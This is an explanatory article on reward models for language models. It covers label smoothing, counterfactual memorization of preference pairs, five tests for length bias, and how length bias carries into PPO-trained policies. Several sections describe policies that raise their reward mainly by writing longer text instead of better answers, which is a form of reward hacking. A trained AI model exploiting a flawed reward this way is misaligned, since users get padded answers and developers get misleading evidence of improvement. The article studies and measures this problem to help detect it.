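In the neural network experiments, β is 0.7. If the model gives the winner a probability of 0.6, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.72. The loss for that pair is then lowest at a margin of log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94, instead of at infinity. When the data contain many comparisons between the same two responses, the scores adjust faster than the labels and fit the data. With few comparisons, the labels move toward 0.5 before the scores have changed much, so those comparisons lose most of their influence. Cohere also trained its reward models on probabilities instead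 of definite choices, which limits the best margin in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues tested smoothing on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using labels from a 6-billion-parameter model. On a public data set of helpful and harmless answers, ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with smoothing continued to fall. On Reddit summaries, ordinary training with the same settings reduced test accuracy much less. Those settings included the learning rate, so the learning rate alone can't determine whether repeating the data hurts.

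Some of the stability may come from returning to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which Zhu and colleagues found useful and which alone prevents a bad epoch from doing lasting damage. Smoothing also has to stop at some point. They prove that, with unlimited data, it converges only when all responses have the same score, so a developer who continues too long would eventually erase the preferences. The method addresses random noise in rare comparisons. If longer responses win throughout the data, the comparisons support one another, so smoothing should not weaken them.

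### Measuring memorization pair by pair

A training-validation gap shows how much a model memorizes on average but not which pairs it memorizes. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, answered that question with a measure called counterfactual memorization, which researchers had previously applied to language models and machine translation. For each pair it is

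average probability of the chosen response winning, over models trained on the pair
− average probability of the chosen response winning, over models not trained on the pair

A pair with a first average of 0.95 and a second of 0.40 has a counterfactual memorization of 0.55, so the models get it right mainly because they trained on it. A pair with averages of 0.97 and 0.92 has a value of 0.05. The two averages always come from the same pair, so differences in difficulty or label quality can't create a false gap, as they can when the training and validation sets contain different pairs. The measure is also 0.05 for a pair with averages of 0.30 and 0.25, so Verhoeven and colleagues analyzed the two averages separately as well.

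They trained the same kind of reward model on 25 subsets of each data set, with every pair in 20 subsets and absent from the other five. They assigned whole users, not single pairs, to the subsets to keep a user's tastes from leaking into models trained without that user's data. The measure therefore also includes whatever a model learns about a user from the user's other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider that effect small, because memorization varied much more among the pairs of one user than between users.

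The two data sets come from people who rated answers to their own prompts:

- PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from some 1,400 users in 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, the responses came from a pool of 21 language models, and the users rated each one from 1 to 100. In later turns, two responses came from the model that had won the first turn.
- The English part of Community Alignment that they used has about 137,000 pairs from roughly 770 users in India and the United States. One language model wrote all four responses in each turn, and the users marked only the best one.

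Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2. To save computation, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, here with about 2 percent as many parameters. Other researchers have found that models trained this way memorize less than equally good models with all their weights trained, so training all the weights would probably have led to more memorization.

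The reward models were deliberately trained for three epochs, although one gave the best results. Between the first epoch and the third, their accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment. The findings therefore describe reward models trained somewhat too long, not the checkpoints a careful developer would choose. The declines also support the one-epoch rule on these two data sets, though they are small.

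In these runs, the training loss fell abruptly at the start of each new epoch, when the models were trained again on the same pairs. A sudden drop at the start of the second epoch shows that the model has retained something specific about the pairs from the first. This warning sign takes no extra work to check because it appears in the training curve.

### Which properties go with memorization

To find out what the memorized pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 features, including its length, vocabulary, politeness and emotional tone, and whether it complied with the request. They added the information in the data sets about users and the models that wrote the responses. They then used a small neural network to predict the two averages, and the gap between them, based on the differences between the chosen and rejected responses.

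On held-out pairs, the predictions explained 56 percent of the variation in the first average on PRISM and 63 percent on Community Alignment. They explained 52 and 38 percent for the second average, and 39 and 33 percent for counterfactual memorization itself. Some of the unexplained variation in memorization must be noise, since each pair was absent from only five training runs.

They measured the influence of each feature with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The table shows the average size of the contribution for the most relevant groups of features, without regard to its direction:

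| Data set | Group of features | Models trained on the pair | Models not trained on it | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM | Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Community Alignment | Strength of the user's preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
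| Community Alignment | User's background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community Alignment | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

**Strong preferences.** The reward models memorized pairs in which the user liked one response much better than the other. On PRISM, the models did steadily better on pairs they had trained on as the difference between the user's ratings grew. On pairs they hadn't trained on, a larger difference helped little except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a waste of memory, because they think a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorize the difficult ones.

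It is less clear that these cases were easy for the reward model. If they had been, a strong preference should have made them easier to predict without training on them, and it mostly didn't. A user may have strong reasons for a preference that don't show in the text. The training loss for PRISM also included preference strength, following a method from Meta's Llama 2, whose developers had noticed that it helped on clearly different responses and hurt on similar ones. This could explain part of the result but not all of it, because the effect also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. For that data set, however, Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several users had answered.

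Reward models can also learn traces of how their data was produced. On PRISM, memorization depended most on which language models had written the responses. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking. When users preferred a response from an unpopular language model, reward models that hadn't trained on the pair usually got it wrong, while those that had trained on it did much better. They had learned to recognize the style of popular language models and memorized the exceptions. Recognizing these styles helps only as long as the same language models keep producing the responses, which may be one reason that the reward models of Hong and colleagues lost accuracy on responses from new models.

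Community Alignment has only one writer, so the reward models could not use style for the same purpose. They memorized the training pairs from users with at most a secondary education and did poorly on new pairs from them. Verhoeven and colleagues found no notable difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but unlike other users, nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorized this trait, which the models could infer only from prompts and preferences. The results would look much the same if these users' choices were harder to predict and the models had memorized them one by one.

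**Exceptions to the length rule.** Length and complexity mattered about twice as much for new pairs as for pairs the models had trained on. The models tended to get a pair right without having trained on it when the chosen response was longer or more complex, but they had to memorize pairs in which it was shorter or simpler. They also favored responses that complied with the request, and memorized the cases in which users preferred a refusal.

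A second analysis supports this. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data into a small number of recognizable features, on the differences between chosen and rejected responses. On PRISM, the pairs the models got right only after training on them often had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. The pairs they got right whether or not they had trained on them tended to have long, neutral responses that did what the user asked. On Community Alignment, the features were much harder to tell apart.

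These findings are all associations. Long responses may differ from short ones in ways that the 84 features don't capture, and many of the features came from language models or other automatic classifiers. Verhoeven and colleagues note that proving a cause would require controlled edits to the models' internal representations. They repeated the PRISM experiment with a model of 3 billion parameters and ten training runs. The same groups of features predicted memorization, and the larger model memorized slightly more without doing much better on new pairs. This result is only weak evidence about reward models with 10 billion parameters or more.

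### Looking for memorized exceptions

A reward model that always prefers the longer response is equally accurate on training and validation pairs if longer responses win equally often in both, but memorizing the exceptions in the training set creates a gap. If the longer response wins in 700 of 1,000 training pairs, a model that follows this length rule but has memorized 250 of the 300 exceptions is 95 percent accurate on those pairs. On new pairs with the same proportion of longer winners, it can use only the length rule, so its accuracy falls to 70 percent. The entire 25-point gap comes from pairs in which the shorter response won. Testing for length bias on the training pairs would reveal little, because the model gets most of the exceptions right.

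A developer can look for this pattern with two models instead of 25, though two are only enough to compare groups of pairs, not to measure individual ones. The developer divides the prompts into two halves, keeping each user's prompts together, trains one reward model on each half, and scores all the pairs with both. Every pair then has one score from a model that trained on it and one from a model that didn't. Suppose that when the longer response won, accuracy is 95 percent for models that trained on the pair and 90 percent for models that didn't, but when the shorter response won, it is 90 and 45 percent. The gap is 5 points in the first group and 45 in the second, as one would expect if the models had learned to prefer longer responses and memorized the exceptions. Wrong labels could produce the same numbers if they were more common among pairs in which the shorter response won, so the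 developer should have a sample of those pairs judged again before blaming length.

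## How do you test whether a reward model prefers longer or shorter responses?

Five tests can check for length bias without training a model. All five use response lengths, four use the reward model's scores, and three use the labels. Another way to look for length bias is to train two reward models on different halves of the data, but this is more complicated and takes more compute.

To compare the tests, suppose an engineer holds out 1,000 preference pairs, each with one response exactly 100 tokens longer than the other. The longer response is the chosen one in 600 pairs, and the shorter response is chosen in 400. The reward model ranks 690 pairs correctly, an unremarkable accuracy of 69 percent.

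### How often does the longer response win?

The first test concerns the data and not the reward model:

length-heuristic accuracy = pairs in which the chosen response is longer / pairs in which the lengths differ

In the invented data, the longer response wins in 60 percent of pairs, so the word counter would score 60 percent. On the training pairs, this percentage indicates how much a reward model could gain by learning to prefer longer responses. On the test pairs, it is the accuracy the model would get from that shortcut alone. If the percentage is below 50, shorter responses win more often.

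Average lengths can hide how well a reward model could do by always picking the longer response. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 percent. In a version of the same data, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the chosen response was longer in 58 percent of pairs. These figures are compatible, because if every pair differed by 100 characters, a 58 to 42 split would produce an average difference of exactly 16 characters. Always picking the longer response would then be right 58 percent of the time, 8 points better than guessing.

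Whether preferred responses are longer or shorter also varies between data sets. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports that preferred responses were generally shorter in the preference data for Phi-3 and longer in the data for Llama 3.

Even if the length heuristic is 50 percent accurate on the test pairs, the reward model may have learned a length preference from other data. The 50 percent can also be an average of opposite tendencies, for instance if longer responses win on coding questions and lose in casual conversation.

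### Accuracy when the longer response won and when it lost

The second test divides the labeled pairs into two groups and compares the reward model's accuracy on them:

accuracy split = accuracy when the chosen response is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

The reward model in the example is right on 510 of the 600 pairs in which the longer response won (85 percent) and on 180 of the 400 in which the shorter response won (45 percent, which is worse than chance). The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±6 points.

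Overall accuracy hides this because it averages the two groups, weighted by size: 0.6 · 85 + 0.4 · 45 = 69. A model that is right on 69 percent of the pairs in both groups has the same overall accuracy. The biased model's overall accuracy also depends on how often the longer response wins. It would be 81 percent if the longer response won in 90 percent of the pairs, and 49 percent if it won in 10 percent.

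The engineer could also count how often the model picks the longer response. It does so in the 510 pairs it gets right in the first group and the 220 it gets wrong in the second, or 73 percent of all pairs. People picked the longer response 60 percent of the time, but a model without length bias would do so less often, because random mistakes move the rate toward 50 percent. With 69 percent accuracy in both groups, it would pick the longer response in 414 + 124 = 538 pairs, or 54 percent. The excess is therefore 19 points, not the 13 found by comparing the model with people. For the same reason, a model that picks the longer response exactly as often as people do can still be biased. If its overall accuracy were 69 percent, it would be right on 74 percent of the first group and 61 percent of the second.

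In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) applied the split to language models that compare two answers to a question about an image. These judges pick an answer directly instead of scoring each one, but the calculation is the same. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with the human labels almost equally often (66.5 and 66.9 percent), but their splits were 32.9 and 9.9 points. Llama-3.2-90B had an accuracy of 65.3 percent and a split of 26.7 points. The splits varied little when the researchers recomputed them on many random subsets of the two groups.

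Reward models differ just as much. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured length in characters on RewardBench, a benchmark of labeled pairs:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, built on Llama 3 | 95.1% | 77.9% | 17.2 points |
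| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 89.9% | 89.3% | 0.6 points |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 96.7% | 95.7% | 1.0 points |

Wrong labels can also create a split if they are more common among pairs in which the shorter response won. Zou and colleagues found many labeling errors in their two benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing the judges.

### Correlation among responses to one prompt

Without labels, the engineer can still check whether longer responses get higher scores. The most direct measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It should compare responses to the same prompt, so the engineer first subtracts the prompt's averages:

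correlation between (score − average score for the prompt) and (length − average length for the prompt)

If all the margins in the invented data have the same size, the correlation is (730 − 270) / 1,000 = 0.46.

Pooling raw lengths and scores from different prompts can make a reward model that prefers shorter responses appear to prefer longer ones. Suppose three responses to a factual question have 10, 20 and 30 words and score 3, 2 and 1, while three responses to a request for an essay have 310, 320 and 330 words and score 9, 8 and 7. Within each prompt, shorter responses score higher, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six responses, the correlation is 0.95 because the essay responses are longer and have higher scores.

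Subtracting the averages also removes the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that these constants affect a related measure, the weight on length in the best linear approximation of the scores. They give a version of this measure that does not depend on the constants.

Published correlations often pool responses to different prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overall rank correlations between length and score on RewardBench 2 of 0.37 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork, both with 8 billion parameters. The confidence intervals extend about 0.02 either way, but they account for sampling error, not for the effect of mixing prompts.

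A correlation can also miss a preference that changes direction. If responses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens score 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is zero, even though the reward model favors longer responses up to 300 tokens and shorter ones beyond that. A rank correlation is also zero. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern when they fitted a curve to the scores of their own reward models. Scores rose steeply with length among short responses, then leveled off, and in some cases fell slightly among the longest. The accuracy split can also miss such a preference, because the opposite effects can cancel out. Plotting the average centered score for several ranges of length can help, as can computing the split separately for pairs of short responses and pairs of long ones.

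### Regression on the length difference

The accuracy split treats a difference of one token like a difference of 500. Logistic regression uses the size of the difference as well:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · (length of the chosen response − length of the rejected one)

Here p is the probability that the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The slope β₁ measures the length preference, and β₀ gives the accuracy the model would have if both responses were equally long.

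In the invented data, the log-odds of a correct decision are 1.73 at 85 percent accuracy and −0.20 at 45 percent. The intercept β₀ is halfway between them, at 0.77, which means 68 percent accuracy when the responses are equally long. The slope is 0.0097 per token, so 100 extra tokens on the chosen response multiply the odds of a correct decision by 2.6.

The accuracy at equal length, which is the intercept, is 68 percent. This is almost the same as the overall accuracy of 69 percent, so an engineer who looked only at these two numbers would miss the bias. They are close because the data are fairly balanced, so length helps the model on some pairs and hurts it on others. If the longer response had won in 90 percent of the pairs, the overall accuracy would have been 81 percent and the intercept would still have been 68 percent. Comparing the intercept with the overall accuracy therefore shows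 whether length inflates a result, but it is the slope that shows whether the model has a length preference.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) used the regression to control for length in a study of social bias. In one test, five reward models scored two continuations of a sentence about a person: one that fit the context but expressed a stereotype, and one that was unrelated to the context. Four of the models preferred the stereotyped continuation in 87 to 95 percent of pairs. The stereotyped continuations were also longer, averaging 8.4 words against 6.6, so a preference for longer responses could have produced this result.

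Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reading the regression at equal length changed the models' preferences only slightly, by at most 0.11 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two choices). The value for Skywork's reward model, for example, went from −1.90 to −1.92. The researchers also replaced each unrelated sentence with one from another item that was almost exactly as long as the stereotyped continuation. All five models kept the direction of their preference, and it became slightly stronger. This second check is valuable because it does not depend on the shape of the regression curve.

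The same five models did prefer longer text on another test, where they scored two descriptions of a situation, one more pleasant than the other. The slopes ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 per token, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds that the longer description scored higher by between 2 and 4. Accuracy at equal length still stayed within 3 percentage points of raw accuracy for every model. The two kinds of description averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words, so the preference hurt about as often as it helped.

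One of those models, INF-ORM, had a slope of 0.128 per token on the descriptions, but its accuracy split on RewardBench is only 1 point. The split is probably small because INF-ORM gets about 96 percent of the RewardBench pairs right, which leaves few decisions for length to change. On the descriptions it was right only 42 percent of the time, partly because the prompt was odd for a reward model. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, its accuracy rose to 69 percent. A small split on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence that length won't affect a reward model's choices on hard pairs.

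The regression needs pairs with a range of length differences. In another of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's data sets, the responses in each pair differ by one pronoun and have the same number of tokens, so the regression can't estimate a slope. In the invented data, no pair has responses of equal length, so the 68 percent depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### The length of the best-of-N winner

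The fifth test looks at the responses that best-of-N would return to a user. The engineer computes

excess length = length of the highest-scoring response − average length of all N responses

averaged over the prompts. The invented pairs can serve as samples with N = 2. The winner is 50 tokens longer than the pair's average in 730 cases and 50 tokens shorter in 270, so the excess is 23 tokens. A larger N usually makes the excess larger, so results are comparable only for the same N and the same language model.

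*PIKA* (2025) reports such a test on 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5 percent. The reward model picked the longest of the five for 30.8 percent of the prompts, and the pooled correlation between length and score was 0.31. The paper reasonably concludes that length is not the dominant factor, but a random choice would pick the longest response only 20 percent of the time, and with 5,000 prompts that difference is too large to be explained by chance.

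In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per prompt, ranked them by score and plotted the average length at each rank. Because the plot covers all the responses, not just the highest-scoring one, it shows whether length rises steadily with rank or only among the top few.

### How a preference for shorter responses appears

If a reward model prefers shorter responses, the signs reverse, but some tests have a neutral point other than zero. The table compares the invented reward model with two others that also have an overall accuracy of 69 percent on the same pairs. The length-heuristic accuracy is 60 percent in every column because it depends only on the data.

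| | Prefers longer | No length preference | Prefers shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the chosen response is longer | 510 of 600 | 414 of 600 | 360 of 600 |
| Correct when it is shorter | 180 of 400 | 276 of 400 | 330 of 400 |
| Accuracy split | 40 points | 0 | −22.5 points |
| Picks the longer response | 73% | 54% | 43% |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.46 | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| Effect of 100 extra tokens on the odds | × 2.6 | × 1 | × 0.56 |
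| Accuracy at equal length | 68% | 69% | 73% |
| Excess length of the winner | 23 tokens | 4 tokens | −7 tokens |

The split and the slope are zero for the model without a length preference. Its correlation and the excess length of its winners are slightly positive because people chose the longer response more often and the model's choices partly match theirs. A weak preference for shorter responses could cancel this effect and bring the correlation and the excess length to zero.

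Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from GRM's scores, and its split went from 0.6 to −2.9 points. They also used GRM to score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The top-scoring response was longer than the lowest-scoring one in 55 percent of cases before the penalty and 26 percent after it.

With the same penalty, the tests gave conflicting results for FsfairX. Its split on RewardBench was still 8.3 points in favor of longer responses, but its top-scoring response was longer than its lowest-scoring one only 41 percent of the time. The five responses came from a single language model and were probably closer in quality than the benchmark pairs, so the penalty could decide more of the comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a reward model's measured reliance on length depends on the responses used to test it. Engineers should therefore test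 a reward model on responses like those it will score.

Judges can favor shorter responses even without a length penalty. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Pro, shown pairs of correct answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, strongly preferred short, direct answers to long ones with false starts. The false starts, rather than the length, may explain this preference.

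### Choosing how to measure length

Which of two responses is longer can depend on whether you count tokens, words or characters. Code, numbers and some languages take many tokens per word, and a response with a few long words can have more characters than one with many short words. Tokens are closest to what the reward model processes, but different models divide text differently, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez used each model's own tokenizer. Character counts are the same for every model, which makes them useful for comparing reward models. If the result changes with the unit, the model may be responding to something like code or formatting.

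The choice between a difference and a ratio matters more. Ten extra tokens are a lot in a 15-word description but very little in a 500-word answer. If INF-ORM's slope of 0.128 per token held for a difference of 100 tokens, the odds would change by a factor of more than 300,000. When lengths vary widely, the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths is a better measure, because a doubling then counts the same for short and long responses.

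Truncated responses need separate treatment. If the scoring software cuts every text at 2,048 tokens, the reward model receives the same number of tokens from a 3,000-token response as from a 5,000-token one. Using their original lengths will weaken any measured relation between length and score, so the engineer should use the length after the cut. Responses can also be truncated earlier, when the language model reaches its output limit and stops in the middle of a sentence. These responses are among the longest in the sample and may get low scores because they are unfinished, which looks like a preference for shorter responses. Running the tests with and without truncated responses shows how much they affect the results.

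### When longer responses are better

A reward model that agreed with people on all 1,000 invented pairs would pick the longer response 60 percent of the time. Its within-prompt correlation would be 0.20, and the responses it picked would be 10 tokens longer than average. This preference for length would not be a fault if people chose those responses for explaining more.

The accuracy split avoids that false alarm, because a model that is always right has a split of zero. But this assumes the labels are not themselves biased by length. If people had chosen padded answers for their length, a reward model that matched their choices perfectly would also have a split of zero. The split can also be large for a model with no length bias if one group of pairs is harder. For example, longer winners might beat answers that left out half the task, while shorter winners were only slightly clearer than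 the answers they beat.

An independent measure of quality helps separate a preference for length from a preference for better answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between answers to clinical questions with ratings on a detailed rubric. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but they were often no better on the criteria that matter for safety. With such ratings, an engineer can add the difference in quality to the regression and see how much of the slope for length remains. Any aspect of quality that the ratings leave out can still be mistaken for an effect of length.

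Zou and colleagues tested one candidate, the amount of information in an answer. They had GPT-4o label which of two answers was more informative, then computed the accuracy split by informativeness instead of length. With GPT-4o as the judge, the split was 59.0 points for informativeness and 32.9 for length. They then padded the shorter answers with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information, and kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. The informativeness split fell to 44.6 points, so most of it did not depend on a difference in length. However, the padding may have made the shorter answers worse, in which case some of the remaining 44.6 points come from the judge penalizing repetition.

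## Where does the preference for length come from, and what does it do to the trained model?

Labelers often have a good reason to choose the longer of two responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies language models as judges and divides what makes them prefer a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length. Information mass, the amount of information in the response, does depend on length, and the paper found that length affects the verdict mainly through it. A reward model trained on such verdicts can learn to reward information, length or both.

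Better responses are usually longer, which makes it hard to measure how much people favor length itself. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs that the researchers had generated at different levels of quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, and people preferred it 66.9 percent of the time. They could have been following quality, length or both. The researchers then had some of the same people judge new versions of the pairs in which the worse output was longer, but they warn that rewriting an output to a target length can also change its quality.

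Many preference data sets now come from AI labelers, which on average favor length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, reports that the judges favored longer responses by an average of 4.7 percentage points more than human annotators did, or 6.5 points without the three least reliable judges. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen2.5-7B favored longer responses slightly less than people did. When people called a comparison a tie but an AI judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7 percent of the time. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges ranking medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and up to 3 places better on a set of longer conversations. These rank differences are based on answers to the same question and account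 for which model wrote them, but longer answers may still have contained more useful information.

### A small imbalance and a strong correlation

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed the preference for length from the data through the reward model to the policy. They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three data sets:

- WebGPT has about 19,600 comparisons in which people judged answers to open-ended questions.
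- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as chosen.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot responses that nobody compared. A language model wrote both responses, one with a prompt that encouraged a helpful answer and one with a prompt that encouraged an unhelpful answer, and the first counts as chosen.

The table compares a rule that always picks the longer response with the reward models trained on each data set. The correlations are averages over sets of eight responses to the same prompt.

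| Data set | Accuracy of picking the longer response | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The length imbalance is largest in RLCD, where no labeler could have introduced it. It must come from how the language model writes, presumably because the model writes shorter responses when prompted to be unhelpful.

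WebGPT has the smallest imbalance but the highest correlation, so the imbalance alone can't determine how closely the scores follow length. How much else the reward model has learned also matters. On WebGPT, the reward model was only 6 points more accurate than the length rule, compared with 10 points on Stack and 17 on RLCD. Starting from a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, improved accuracy only slightly.

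In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in reward models trained on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. When they plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against the logarithm of their lengths, the scores rose with length. They call the correlation strong, but the coefficients they report for three reward models are only about 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18.

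Reward models can also favor shorter responses. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on judgments of harmlessness, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and a policy trained against it did not write longer responses. They point out that short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless.

### How a small imbalance becomes a strong rule

Suppose one response in every pair is 100 tokens longer than the other, and the longer one wins 55.7 percent of the time, as in WebGPT. If a reward model can use only length, its training loss is lowest when the longer response scores

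log(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23

higher than the shorter one. The model then predicts that the longer response has a 55.7 percent chance of winning, which describes the labels accurately. But its ranking is far more one-sided than the labels, because the longer response gets the higher score in every pair. Best-of-N would pick the longest response every time, although people preferred the shorter one in 44 percent of comparisons.

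Length would decide fewer comparisons if the reward model had also learned to recognize quality. If a correct answer scored 2 points higher than an incorrect one, a 0.23-point advantage for length would matter only between answers of nearly equal quality. Such a small advantage can decide most comparisons only if the other differences in score are small too.

Singhal and colleagues found that when a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually given the longer response the higher score. They trained reward models for five epochs, recorded the margin of every training pair in each epoch, and averaged each pair's margins from the second epoch on. Most averages were close to zero, so the models had learned little about most pairs. They then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the chosen response was the longer one. It usually was in the groups with large positive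 margins, but it was usually the shorter one in the groups with large negative margins, where the models had scored the rejected response higher.

The researchers suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, have too much influence on training. Their plots don't prove this, because any model whose scores depended mainly on length would produce the same pattern. When they trained reward models on only the pairs with small margins, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. The easy pairs are therefore at most part of the explanation. Accuracy also fell on all three datasets.

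Reward models also exaggerate features other than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 training pairs behind four reward models. When only one response in a pair contained technical jargon, it was the chosen response 54.4 percent of the time. On rewritten responses that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. Across five features, including length, the average correlation between feature and preference was 0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the people judging these rewrites slightly disliked the features that the models rewarded.

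### Longer responses or better ones?

Singhal and colleagues next trained policies against their reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Average scores also rose, which could mean that the policy wrote better responses of the same length or that it wrote more of the long responses that the reward model already scored highly.

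To separate the two, the researchers grouped the responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins. In each bin, they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its number of responses, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

Suppose there are only two bins and 100 responses before and after training:

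| | Short responses | Long responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80, average score 0 | 20, average score 1 | 0.20 |
| After training | 20, average score 0.1 | 80, average score 1.1 | 0.90 |

The total gain is 0.70, but the average score within each bin rose by only 0.1. The non-length reward gain is therefore 0.1, or 14 percent of the total. The other 0.6 comes from the 60 additional long responses, since long responses already scored one point more than short ones before training.

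In the experiments, the non-length share was 2 percent on WebGPT, 53 percent on Stack and 27 percent on RLCD. Stack's share may be high partly because its responses were already close to the length limit before training and could not grow much.

The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is less precise than it looks because few responses after training were as short as those from before, so few length bins contained enough of both to compare. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 57 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

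This analysis shows where the higher scores come from, but not whether the responses improved. If the longer responses contain more useful information, some of the gain attributed to length is a real improvement. The gains within the bins may be worthless if the reward model is wrong about quality.

### A policy trained on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a response says:

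reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest at the target length, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they took the longest of eight responses from the untrained policy. The table shows how often each method beat a single response from the untrained policy, with average lengths in parentheses.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
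|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on human preferences, upvotes or synthetic preferences. With 500 comparisons per result, chance can move a win rate by about 4 points, so the first two rows are effectively tied.

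The judges in these comparisons were language models simulating human annotators, and the researchers acknowledge that these judges may also favor length. But that bias can't fully explain the results, because on both WebGPT and RLCD the policy trained with the formula wrote shorter responses than the longest-of-eight method and won more often. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty is the reason. Repetitive text is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that has to write more without drifting far from that model may do better to add detail rather than repeat itself.

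The experiment shows that a reward with no information about quality can produce an apparent improvement. A higher win rate after training therefore doesn't prove that the reward model recognizes good answers.

### Balancing the data by length

If the imbalance in the data causes the preference, removing it should help. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length and discarded pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost in every group. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in 600 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 400, they would discard 200 of the 600. They then trained new reward models and policies:

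| Data set | Reward model accuracy | Correlation between score and length | Average response length of the policy | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Stack | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 257 → 148 tokens | 57% |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 94 → 82 tokens | 44% |

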